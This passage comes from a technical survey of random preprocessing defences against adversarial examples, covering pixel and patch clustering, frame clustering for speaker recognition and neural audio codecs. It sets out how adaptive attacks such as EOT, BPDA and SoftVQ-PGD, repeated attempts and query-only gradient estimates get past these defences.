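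The base classifier also matters. Zhang and Liang put RandMix in front of a network trained on FGSM examples. On its own, the network had 18.4%, 10.7% and 5.8% accuracy under PGD. Adding RandMix raised this to 62.9%, 54.2% and 39.5%, better than any defence in the table.

### RandDisc on digits

On MNIST, Zhang and Liang gave the attacker 40 steps and 20 gradients per step. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, RandDisc raised the accuracy of an ordinary network from 12.0% to 94.4%. Noise alone also raised accuracy, but by much less.

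Clustering without noise has a certified accuracy of 96.43%, and a training method by Gowal and colleagues that Zhang and Liang cite has one of 97.7%. Both exceed the 94.4% that RandDisc kept under this attack, so the noise has no clear advantage on digits.

The random defences lowered the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, which has 92.7% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Zhang and Liang suggest that this network is tuned to unprocessed digits, while the FGSM-trained ImageNet network is weak enough to leave room for improvement.

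### How strong the attack on RandDisc was

The results suggest that the attack was strong. When Zhang and Liang replaced the usual loss with one that rewards confident errors, RandMix's accuracy changed little, to 61.0%, 49.0% and 26.4%. Reusing the RandMix images against RandDisc also seems to have worked. If the perturbations had transferred badly, RandDisc would have scored far above RandMix, but their accuracies differ by at most about five points at every budget. RandDisc's lower clean accuracy could hide slightly weaker transfer.

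The larger doubt concerns the attack on RandMix, which used ten steps, few for an attack on preprocessing. If each step is a tenth of the budget, a pixel value reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction all ten times. Averaging more gradients made the attack much stronger, with diminishing returns, and Zhang and Liang stopped at 100 to save computation.

RandMix also gives a weak signal for many pixels. On MNIST, with centres at 0 and 1 and noise of 0.15, its output changes noticeably only if the noisy value lands within about 0.05 of the border between clusters. A pixel at 0.10 lands there in less than 1% of draws, so there is an 84% chance that none of the 20 draws gives it a substantial gradient. Such pixels rarely change cluster, so missing them may barely weaken the attack. BPDA would give a signal in every draw. Running both attacks with more steps, and counting an image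 as robust only if it withstands both, would give a more reliable estimate of robustness.

### Patches instead of pixels

Dong and Mao report much higher robust accuracy for their two patch methods, pRD and swRD. On CIFAR-10 they used an ordinary ResNet-18 with 89.71% clean accuracy and ran PGD for 20 steps, each one tenth of the perturbation budget. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the preprocessing defences and three forms of adversarial training.

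| Defence | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 78.59 | 71.27 | 63.49 | 47.39 | 21.95 |
| MART | 83.07 | 74.25 | 65.39 | 57.57 | 32.19 |
| Fast adversarial training | 85.51 | 73.67 | 65.33 | 58.65 | 22.08 |
| RandDisc, 10 centres | 82.64 | 59.10 | 40.68 | 19.77 | 3.54 |
| pRD, 2 × 2 patches, 10 centres | 62.84 | 59.11 | 56.65 | 52.82 | 45.29 |
| swRD, 3 × 3 patches, 25 centres | 81.03 | 75.32 | 71.46 | 66.88 | 56.03 |
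| swRD, 4 × 4 patches, 25 centres | 77.57 | 74.03 | 71.16 | 68.04 | 62.04 |

RandDisc's result at 16/255 is not surprising, because Dong and Mao used noise with a standard deviation of only 4/255. The attacker could change a pixel by four times that amount, so the noise did little to hide the change.

At 8/255, swRD's 68.04% is higher than the 64% of the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, even though swRD's classifier had no adversarial training. But the *VanillaBench* models were tested with AutoAttack, which is a much harder test than the 20 steps of PGD used on swRD.

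swRD's accuracy falls little as the attack's budget grows, which also suggests gradient masking. With 4 by 4 patches, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers swRD's accuracy by only 6 points, while fast adversarial training loses more than 36. On MNIST, swRD's accuracy falls only from 98.80% without an attack to 95.59% at a budget of 0.32, almost a third of the range from black to white.

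Dong and Mao call the attack white-box but do not explain how they passed PGD's gradient through k-means and the choice of the nearest centre, or whether they averaged it over the noise. Their description would also fit PGD on the classifier alone. If they ran that, the table belongs with the tests of JPEG compression and median filters against attackers who are uninformed about the defence.

Even if they computed the gradient through the whole system, standard software would have given only part of it. A k-means centre is the average of the patches in its cluster. For a cluster $C_j$ with centre $c_j$ and noisy patches $p_i + \varepsilon_i$,

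$$c_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i \in C_j}(p_i + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \frac{\partial c_j}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{|C_j|}I.$$

The software treats the assignment of patches to clusters as fixed. In pRD, all patches in a cluster therefore receive the same gradient, so the attacker moves them all in the same way. With ten centres of twelve values each, the gradient contains only 120 different numbers for an image with 3,072 values. The gradient does not show how to push a patch into another cluster, which is how an attacker defeats clustering.

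A convincing test would pass the gradient straight through the patch assignment, as BPDA does, or replace the assignment with a weighted average of centres, as RandMix does. The attacker would average over both kinds of noise and keep adding draws and steps until accuracy stopped falling. Square Attack would check the result without using gradients.

A simpler check is to keep raising the budget. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy on the ten equally common CIFAR-10 classes cannot exceed about 10%. If swRD's accuracy under PGD were still well above 10% at that budget, the attack would certainly be failing.

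Retraining on clustered images also risks gradient masking, which Square Attack exposed in a digit classifier that Feng and colleagues retrained this way. Dong and Mao retrained on clustered images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and report 81.45% accuracy for swRD at 16/255. They put the gain from retraining at 39.65 points, but their main table gives 48.87% for the same settings without retraining, which would make the gain 32.58 points. Their result needs to be tested with Square Attack.

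### Clustering frames of speech

For speech, a system can cluster the sound wave or the features it computes from the wave. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied pixel codebooks, tested 22 kinds of preprocessing, including both of these. A speaker-recognition system identifies who is talking, for example to unlock a bank account. It cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, about 100 per second, and computes features from each.

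Their method, feature compression (FeCo), clusters the frames of each recording:

1. Take the $N$ frames and a ratio $\rho$ below 1, and set the number of clusters to $K = \lceil \rho N \rceil$.
2. Run k-means from $K$ randomly chosen frames.
3. Average the frames in each cluster.
4. Pass the $K$ averages to the rest of the system in place of the $N$ frames.

FeCo worked best at a ratio of 0.2, which shrinks one second of speech from 100 frames to 20. RandDisc replaces every pixel but keeps the image the same size. Unlike RandDisc, FeCo adds no Gaussian noise. Its only randomness is in the choice of starting frames for k-means, which affects both the clusters and the order in which k-means returns them, so FeCo can also shuffle a recording in time. A variant called warped k-means preserves the order. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested FeCo at four stages of feature processing, and it worked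 best at the first, with plain k-means.

They began with uninformed attackers and a ready-made recogniser from Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit. The test had 1,000 recordings of ten speakers. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks could change each sample of the wave by up to 0.002, where samples conventionally run from −1 to 1. The CW attack has no fixed budget, but its confidence setting determines how far past the decision boundary it pushes the input. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

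| Preprocessing | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW $\ell_2$, lowest confidence | CW $\ell_2$, highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 42.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Rounding the wave | 86.8 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 67.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Noise added to the wave | 89.2 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 81.2 | 89.1 | 78.5 |
| FeCo | 94.0 | 70.4 | 16.3 | 20.8 | 91.4 | 42.0 |

FeCo preserves clean accuracy better than adding noise does, but it protects far less against PGD. One reason may be that a small change to the waveform can cause a large change in the features, which may be too large to average away when FeCo clusters the frames.

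### Attacks on FeCo

An attacker who knows about FeCo can use EOT to average over its random starts. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also designed an attack that exploits the compression. It builds adversarial features for the undefended system, then repeats every frame about five times. FeCo should cluster the copies of each frame together and so restore the adversarial features.

It did return almost the same frames, but usually in a different order, and the attack worked less well than EOT. The repeated frames also distort the speech audibly, and turning features back into sound adds errors. White-box attackers using EOT or a higher confidence setting could evade both FeCo and added noise in front of the ordinary recogniser, so neither defence is enough by itself against them.

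The results were better with adversarial training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained AudioNet, a convolutional network, to distinguish 251 speakers, and included the preprocessing in the training. They tested it on 2,887 recordings with adaptive attacks. For the random defences, the attacks averaged over 50 draws at each step.

| AudioNet with adversarial training and | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
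|---|---|---|---|---|
| no preprocessing | 95.67 | 75.20 | 58.19 | 53.83 |
| rounding the wave | 95.74 | 88.19 | 72.12 | 64.08 |
| noise added to the wave | 95.57 | 71.10 | 61.10 | 59.22 |
| FeCo | 97.81 | 95.06 | 93.65 | 85.50 |

On these figures, FeCo adds almost 32 points under the longest attack. The authors then strengthened the attack on a random sample of 1,000 recordings, varying the number of draws from 1 to 300, the number of steps from 1 to 200, and the step size. For FeCo, accuracy stopped falling at about 275 draws and 100 steps, and a step size of one twentieth of the budget lowered it most. Accuracy was then 60.62%, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training alone under the attack settings that were strongest against it.

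The advantage thus shrank from 32 points to 13.62. The standard attack gave an accuracy for FeCo that was about 25 points too high, even though it used 50 draws and 100 steps, more steps than the attacks on RandDisc and swRD. The attacks used to test those two defences were not comparably tuned.

The remaining advantage is better supported than most results for random preprocessing, because Chen, Zhao and colleagues increased each attack setting until further increases no longer helped the attack. However, they varied the settings one after another and tested larger numbers of steps and draws only with the original step size, so a joint search might find a stronger attack.

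They also showed that a large enough perturbation defeats the defence. At a high confidence setting, the CW attack succeeded almost every time, but the voice was then only about 36 times as powerful as the perturbation. Against AudioNet without any defence, the attack succeeded when the voice was nearly 390,000 times as powerful. Accuracy should disappear when the perturbation budget is unlimited, and this result passes that check.

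Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety that random clustering adds to the training data. The rise in clean accuracy from 95.67% to 97.81% supports this. If they are right, FeCo may help mostly during training, and part of the benefit should remain when the defender switches it off at test time. Testing the trained network without FeCo would show how much remains.

Like the gradient through the patch methods, the gradient through FeCo accounts for changes in the cluster averages but not for frames moving from one cluster to another. Averaging over random starts partly compensates by covering many different clusterings. An attack that softens the assignment of frames to clusters might do better, and newer work on speech shows that whether an attack does this can change the conclusion.

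### Neural audio codecs

In the same 2022 experiments, BPDA, with the identity function as its stand-in for computing gradients, defeated rounding and the variable-rate versions of MP3 and AAC but failed against constant-rate compression. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that the constant-rate output was much further from the original wave, partly because the two were no longer aligned in time. They concluded that the attacker needs a better approximation, and did not count the failure as proof of robustness.

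Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, studied this problem in codecs that are themselves neural networks. (ASR is automatic speech recognition, which turns speech into text.) One network encodes the sound as vectors, a series of codebooks rounds them, and another network turns the result back into sound. Each codebook rounds what the previous one left over:

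$$q_k = Q_k(r_k), \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k.$$

Here $r_1$ is the encoder's output, and the decoder receives the sum of all the $q_k$. For example, if a single value is 0.73, a first codebook with centres 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 0.5 and leaves 0.23. A second codebook with centres −0.2, 0 and 0.2 then gives 0.2, so the decoder receives 0.7. If the attacker raises the value to 0.74, the decoder still receives 0.7. At 0.76, the first codebook gives 1 and the second gives −0.2, so the decoder receives 0.8. More codebooks make the rounding finer, which preserves more of both the speech and the perturbation.

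The rounding is deterministic, so these experiments test clustering in a learned space without random noise. The experiments used three codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, at depths from 2 to 32 codebooks. One of two speech recognisers, Whisper or wav2vec 2.0, then transcribed the sound. The measure is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

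Without a codec, Whisper had an error rate of 5.25% on clean speech. PGD raised it to 38.46% at a budget of 0.001 and 76.78% at 0.005. Random noise at the larger budget raised it only to 5.51%. The next table shows Whisper's error rate with preprocessing. The uninformed attacker used 1,000 recordings, and the BPDA attacker used 500 of them.

| Preprocessing | Uninformed PGD, budget 0.001 | Adaptive BPDA, budget 0.005 |
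|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.59 | 59.15 |
| Opus | 19.22 | 21.87 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53 | 7.10 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07 | 7.03 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94 | 7.04 |

In the last three rows, the error rates are lower under the adaptive attack than under the uninformed one, by more than the different samples seem likely to explain. They should be at least as high, because the adaptive attacker knows the codec, has five times the budget, and could have reused the uninformed attacker's perturbations. Prescott and colleagues also found that BPDA hardly raised the loss it was supposed to maximise. BPDA's stand-in treats the entire codec, including both networks, as the identity, and so ignores the codebooks.

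They therefore tried an attack called SoftVQ-PGD. It replaces each rounding step with a weighted average of the codebook entries $e_j$, with weights proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\|r_k - e_j\|_2^2/\tau\big).$$

The attack gradually lowers the temperature $\tau$ from about 1 to 0.1, which brings the average closer to true rounding. The researchers then measured the error rate with the real codec. RandMix uses the same formula, with $\alpha$ in place of $1/\tau$ and no gradual change. This counts in favour of Zhang and Liang's choice of stand-in for RandDisc, although the identity approximates pixel clustering much better than it approximates a whole codec.

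SoftVQ-PGD raised the loss far more than BPDA and generally caused the highest error rates of the three attacks. Under uninformed PGD, a middling number of codebooks often gave the fewest errors, since too few damaged the speech and too many let the perturbation through. Under SoftVQ-PGD, that advantage largely disappeared, and errors often fell or levelled off as the number of codebooks increased, though DAC with Whisper was an exception. A defender who used the uninformed test to choose the number of codebooks would therefore have tuned the defence to the weaker attack.

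Prescott and colleagues do not claim that SoftVQ-PGD is the strongest possible attack. They used one temperature schedule for every codec and depth, and considered only attacks that aim for any wrong transcript rather than a specific one. SoftVQ-PGD also uses the softened codebooks to compute both the loss and the gradient. An attack that used the real codec for the loss and the softened codebooks only for the gradient would avoid optimising the loss of an approximation, and might raise the error rates further.

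## Controlled studies of why random preprocessing fails

Most tests so far measured one defence at a time, so they rarely show whether the noise, the training or the attack settings produced the result. Several studies varied these separately. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compared many ways of perturbing an input and found that random and deterministic perturbations protect about equally well.

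This result makes sense if the protection comes from changing the image rather than from being unpredictable to the attacker. If values are spread evenly, rounding them to eight evenly spaced levels produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.041, so it disturbs an image about as much as Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

### The recovery window

Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute the successes of such defences to a recovery window, the range of noise levels at which the model again labels an attacked image correctly. Weaker noise leaves the image misclassified, and stronger noise hides its subject. They found that adversarial examples close to the original image are unusually sensitive to further disturbance, which is why the window exists.

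The second-order expansion for averaged scores gives a rough idea of its width. Let $h$ be the lead of the correct label over its strongest rival, and suppose the attacker has pushed it down to $-m$. Averaging over noise adds about $\sigma^2 K/2$, where $K$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $h$ at the attacked image. If $K$ is positive, the correct label returns once

$$\sigma > \sqrt{2m/K}.$$

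If $K = 200$ and noise above 0.10 spoils the image, an attacker who stops at $m = 0.25$ leaves a recovery window of noise levels from 0.05 to 0.10. At $m = 1$ the lower end rises to 0.10 and the window closes. If the clean image had a lead of 2 and the lead falls at a steady rate, reaching $m = 1$ takes only a third more perturbation than reaching $m = 0.25$. On a flat boundary $K$ is zero, so a vote has no recovery window.

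Attacks also transfer between these defences, so the attacker needs to know only that the system disturbs its inputs, not how. Dziedzic and Krishnan report a highest accuracy of about 23.8% under transferred attacks, but their table lists up to 46.70% in the row for Laplace noise. Even at the higher figure, the model mislabelled more than half of the images.

### Too little randomness to matter

Against a random defence, attackers usually average gradients over many random draws before each step (EOT). In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) examined whether this averaging is necessary. They first tested a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradient computations per image, the attack fooled the classifier on 100% of images, both with ten steps of five draws each and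 with fifty steps of one draw each.

They then repeated published attacks on five defences with the averaging switched off. Four of these defences are random. The fifth is a deterministic, discontinuous activation function inside the network, but the original attack on it also relied on averaging. The table shows the number of gradient computations per image and the share of attacks that succeeded.

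| Defence | With averaging | Without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000; 100% | 1,000; 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000; 100% | 200; 100% |
| Random removal of neurons | 5,000; 100% | 500; 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100,000; 100% | 40,000; 98.4% |
| Detector that adds noise | 4,000; 100% | 4,000; 96.1% |

For most of these attacks, Gao and colleagues used more steps or smaller ones than the original. A long run of small steps averages over the randomness by itself. In the earlier example, a single draw gives the right sign for a pixel 63% of the time. After 100 steps, the pixel has moved, on average, 63 steps in the right direction and 37 in the wrong one. The net movement of 26 steps is enough if the steps are small. If each step spans the whole allowed range, which is twice the budget, the last draw alone determines where the pixel ends up.

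Averaging over several noise draws starts to help the attacker when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained for smoothing, and tried to force a specific wrong label with perturbations of at most 8/255. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. At $\sigma = 0.25$, plain PGD, which uses one draw per step, did well if it ran long enough.

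### Better attacks on strong randomness

BaRT, which applies several random transformations in a random order, has far more randomness than a random rotation. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found that the original attack on BaRT was weak because of the gradients it used. BaRT's designers had computed these by training a small network to imitate each transformation and running the gradient through the imitations.

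In a re-implementation of BaRT, accuracy at a budget of 16/255 was 52.32% under an attack that used neural networks to imitate the transformations. Accuracy fell to 36.49% when Sitawarin and colleagues instead treated every transformation as if it left the image unchanged, and to 25.24% when they used exact gradients wherever these exist. The attack was therefore weaker with the imitations than without them. One reason is that each output pixel of the imitating network depends only on input pixels within about eleven pixels of it, while cropping an image can move its contents much farther.

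Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type they could. They used 33 kinds of transformation, all with usable gradients, and tuned their strength and frequency with an automatic search. They also improved three parts of the attack used against it.

The usual attack computes a loss for each draw and averages the gradients. Theirs averages the network's raw scores $F_j$ over the draws first and then maximises

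$$\max_{j \ne y} \bar F_j - \bar F_y,$$

the lead of the best wrong label over the correct label $y$. With the usual loss, a draw on which the network is confident and right contributes almost no gradient, so the total depends heavily on which draws happen to come up. With this loss, draws contribute more evenly. The attack also halves the part of the gradient that passes through the network's computing blocks, which favours the direct connections around them and makes gradients from different draws agree more. Finally, each step follows a fading sum of past gradients, combined from several rates of fading. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

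| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12 | 89.04 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13 | 85.46 |
| PGD with EOT | 33.83 | 70.79 |
| Improved attack | 29.91 | 6.34 |

On Imagenette, the improved optimiser alone would have reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without it would have reduced it to 51%. The improvements mattered much less on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack performed poorly, which should caution anyone who treats it as a standard test. It usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification. This is sensible for a deterministic model, but a randomised model that misclassifies an image on one random draw may classify it correctly on the next.

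Sitawarin and colleagues remark that Zhang and Liang approximated the gradient of their preprocessing when they tested RandDisc, which could have weakened the attack. Their attack on RandDisc for photographs used ten steps, while the improved attack needed more than a thousand before accuracy on Imagenette began to level off. Noise and clustering are simpler than a mixture of 33 transformations, so attacking them may take fewer steps.

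### The trade-off between accuracy and protection

A defender could respond to all this by adding more randomness. Gao and colleagues argue that this fails too, for a reason that has nothing to do with weak attacks. Their argument has four premises:

1. Random changes strong enough to hinder an attacker also make an ordinary classifier mislabel many clean inputs.
2. To win back accuracy, the defender trains the classifier on randomly changed inputs, takes a vote over many draws, or does both.
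3. These remedies make the label depend less on the random change. In the limit the classifier $F$ is invariant, which means that $F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)$ for every input $x$ and every draw $\theta$ of the preprocessing $t$.
4. An attacked image is also an input. If it fools an invariant classifier without the preprocessing, it fools it with the preprocessing as well.

It follows that the preprocessing protects less as the defender restores more accuracy.

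The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the fourth. Training on clean images and their noisy copies can make the label stable around clean images without making it stable around attacked ones, which the equation also requires. Gao and colleagues accept that a defence could escape their argument if its randomness changed predictions only for attacked inputs. Randomness has this effect within the recovery window, but an adaptive attacker looks for images outside it.

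In the formal model, each input $x$ is a single number drawn from one of two Gaussians, one for each class, with means 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier returns the sign of $x$, and the attacker may move $x$ by up to 1. The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which shifts and blurs the inputs. Training then moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to undo the shift, and a majority vote removes the effect of the blur.

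Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly labelled inputs that stay correct under attack. The last column of the table gives the share of all inputs that are labelled correctly under attack, which is the usual definition of robust accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |
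| Noise added | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50 |
| Noise added, boundary moved | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50 |
| Majority vote | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |

(The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives the 70.4% as 67.7% in one place, but its formula yields 70.4%.)

The middle column rises and falls as predicted, and the paper proves that it always does so in this model. The last column shows that, on balance, the defence doesn't increase the number of inputs that survive the attack. The defence makes the classifier mislabel some of the vulnerable inputs before the attack, so a larger share of the remaining ones survives. With a budget of 0.5 instead of 1, robust accuracy falls from 69.1% without a defence to 60.9% with noise, and is 63.8% once the boundary has moved.

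The model is a special case because its classifier is linear and its noise has a mean of 1. Cohen and colleagues proved that a vote over noisy copies leaves every linear classifier unchanged. The boundary has to move only because the noise mean is not zero, so zero-mean noise, as in the plain noise step, starts at the third row of the table.

Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to photographs from Imagenette before a ResNet-34 classified them. They ran the same attack before and after training the network on transformed images. Training raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack then succeeded almost every time. They found the same pattern with Gaussian noise of up to 0.5. At noise levels of 0.3 and above, making the network output a chosen label was nearly impossible before training and much easier afterwards.

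Part of that difference may come from the attack, which used one noise draw per step. Gradients probably vary more between draws when the network was not trained with noise. The success rate also excludes images that were misclassified before the attack. Under heavy noise, a network not trained with noise often gives wrong labels whatever the attacker does, so the attacker has little influence over its output, but this does not help the defender.

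The choice of measure also explains an apparent conflict with Dziedzic and Krishnan, who report that input perturbations give almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network was trained on them. Such training can raise the share of all inputs that the system gets right under attack while making it easier for an attack to change the answers it got right before.

### Whether the argument reaches certified classifiers

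Smoothed classifiers have higher certified robustness when their predictions are more consistent under noise. Training with noise makes a classifier give the same label to more of the noisy copies of an input, and on ImageNet it raised certified accuracy from 4% to 49% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Gao and colleagues' argument could be misread as implying that more consistent predictions make these classifiers less robust.

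The conflict disappears when the classifier and the preprocessing are considered separately. Their equation shows that preprocessing adds nothing to a classifier that is already invariant to it. That invariant classifier may still be less fragile than the one the defender started with, because training on noise can change a classifier a great deal. A classifier also cannot be exactly invariant to Gaussian noise unless it gives every image the same label, because such noise can turn any image into any other.

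Invariance to random changes helps more when those changes resemble the attacker's. A classifier that gives an image the same label after rotation may still change the label after tiny changes in pixel values. But if it gives the same label to nearly all noisy copies of an image, the smoothing proof guarantees that deliberate changes up to a certain size won't alter that label.

Gao and colleagues exempt randomised smoothing from their criticism because it certifies the robustness of a given decision. This exemption applies to little beyond the guarantee itself, which covers only small changes. For an input of 224 by 224 colour pixels, an attack budget of 8/255 per colour value allows an $\ell_2$ change of about 12.2, while a certificate with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 noisy copies covers a change of at most 1.9. Gao and colleagues' successful attacks on noise-trained networks therefore don't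 contradict any certificate.

*Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary by the same team, suggests using randomness differently, in tasks that split into independent parts, each of which is enough to give the answer. For example, a system that listens for a spoken keyword could use one randomly chosen frequency band at a time. It would be accurate on every band, and the attacker would have to spoil all of them. This would avoid the trade-off, but only if a perturbation for one band does not carry over to the others.

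### Repeated attempts

All these accuracies describe an attacker with one try per image. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a system has 90% robust accuracy on a single try, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The attacker may not even need a perturbation. If the noise alone causes an error on a clean image in 5% of draws, submitting the unaltered image 20 times produces at least one error about 64% of the time.

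The formula requires the probability for each image, not the average over a test set. If the defence fails on 20% of draws for half of the images and never fails for the other half, the average is again 10%, but 20 attempts succeed on only 49% of images. Published accuracies rarely distinguish these cases. The tuned defence of Sitawarin and colleagues on Imagenette had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 85.46% on average over fresh draws, and 77.34% if a single error at any point of the attack counted as a failure. They did not study attackers who retry, and note that the best attack for retrying would differ from EOT, because the attacker would no longer care about the average draw.

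*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) concludes that randomised defences are less secure in deployment than their deterministic versions. It recommends that defences against white-box attackers avoid randomness where possible, and gives evidence that removing it makes testing simpler without weakening a truly robust defence. A deterministic system always gives the same answer to the same image, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting a failed image and has to find a slightly different one that works.

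A vote over many draws has nearly the same effect. If each noisy copy gets the wrong label with probability 0.1, a majority of 101 copies is practically never wrong, however often the attacker tries. *Stochastic Security* (2020) applies this idea to a defence that cleans images by a long random process. It defines the classifier as the average output over all draws, which is deterministic, and requires attackers to average over enough draws before they claim success. The ten to thirty draws usually used in the literature may be too few. This is the right test for a system that averages its outputs, but if a system classifies each image only once, the attacker succeeds whenever that draw gives the wrong label.

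*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) breaks a series of defences and concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that makes no principled use of it.

### Too much steadiness

A defence that makes a model's predictions more stable can go too far, so that the prediction stays the same even when the true label changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced this failure in the best adversarially trained and certified models of the time. They made small changes to images, within the range in which the models were provably robust, that led people to label the images differently but left the models' predictions unchanged.

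Rounding the pixels of digit images to two levels shows how this can happen. Every value below 0.5 becomes black, so a grey stroke with a value of 0.45 vanishes before the classifier receives the image. If that stroke turns a 1 into a 7, a person reads 7 but the classifier still outputs 1. A certificate for this image would be formally correct even though the label is wrong, because it guarantees only that the label stays the same.

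Tramèr and colleagues show that defences against ordinary adversarial examples lower accuracy on examples of the opposite type, where a change alters the label a person would give but not the model's prediction. They trace the problem to features in standard datasets that predict the label too robustly, so that a model can rely on them and ignore changes that matter to people. The danger grows with the size of the change allowed. It is real for digits, where researchers often allow changes of 0.3 or more, but a change of 8/255 to a photograph will seldom turn its subject into something else.

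### Training the preprocessing against the attacker

Adding noise and rounding to evenly spaced values require almost no training, but many defences train a neural network to clean the input. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) examines why such a network can make the whole system less robust to a white-box attacker. One cause is that the network is trained on examples that attack only the classifier. Training on better examples did not completely solve the problem, and the paper suggests that the cleaning network may itself be easy to attack. When the full system was attacked, the network's output contained more unwanted noise than the attacked image it was given.

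The proposed remedy is to train the cleaning network on attacks against the complete system, with a loss term that penalises the network's own vulnerability. Training changes only this network and leaves the classifier's weights fixed, so a defender can use the method with a classifier that is too expensive to retrain.

Sitawarin and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier behind fixed random transformations. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under their improved attack from 29.91% to 41.30%, still below the 45.30% and 46.89% of two adversarially trained models without preprocessing. On Imagenette, accuracy rose only from 6.34% to 8.68%, while the better of the two models without preprocessing reached 37.10%. They attribute the poor results to the attack used in training, which took only 50 steps. Because of the randomness, the full attack needs more than a thousand, and running that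 many for every training image was not feasible for them.

DRIFT's accuracy fell as Guesmi and Shafique averaged over more draws, which fits the view that part of the measured robustness of random defences comes from poor gradient estimates. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reaches the same conclusion as Dziedzic and Krishnan, that attackers need not know the exact preprocessing. Only a limited number of preprocessing steps are in common use, so attackers can approximate them and build attacks that transfer.

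The proposed defence makes the preprocessing depend on a secret key. It encrypts the file in blocks of 16 bytes with AES, a standard cipher, before the classifier receives it. An attacker can know the algorithm but lacks the key, so they cannot predict how changing one byte will scramble its whole block. This scrambling also makes the defence hard to apply to photographs, because an image classifier has to treat nearly identical images alike.

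## Query-only attackers and deployed systems

The attacks that defeated noise in earlier sections mostly computed gradients from the model's weights. A query-only attacker must estimate from the system's outputs how changes to the input affect the score. Noise far too weak to stop a white-box attacker can make these estimates unreliable with little loss of clean accuracy.

### Estimating a slope from two outputs

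Suppose the system returns a score $s$. The attacker picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, sends the image $x$ and a copy moved a distance $L$ along $u$, and divides the difference in score by $L$. This gives the slope in one direction, and combining many such slopes gives an estimate of the gradient. If the defender adds fresh noise to every query, the attacker instead measures

$$\frac{s(x + Lu + n_1) - s(x + n_2)}{L}.$$

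The linear score from the first section has 3,072 input values and weights of size 0.01. A probe of length 0.1 in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.001. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value shifts each output by about 0.0055, so the difference between two outputs has an error of about 0.0078, nearly eight times the change caused by the probe. The attacker has to repeat the pair of queries about 60 times and average the results before the error is as small as that change, which takes about 120 queries for a single direction. Ordinary users hardly notice the same noise, because a shift of 0.0055 changes the label only if the score was already almost zero.

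Repeating each probe is a poor way to estimate a gradient, however. Let $r = 2\sigma^2 d/L^2$ be the variance of the error divided by that of the signal. If the attacker spends $N$ pairs of queries and repeats each direction $M$ times, the angle $\theta$ between the estimated and the true gradient of a linear score satisfies approximately

$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{N}{N + d\,(M + r)}.$$

With 10,000 queries (5,000 pairs), the cosine is 0.79 without noise. With noise, it is 0.16 if every pair tests a new direction and 0.11 if the attacker repeats each direction 60 times. The attacker does much better with a longer probe. At $L = 1$, which changes each value by less than 5/255, $r$ falls from 61 to 0.6 and the cosine rises to 0.71.

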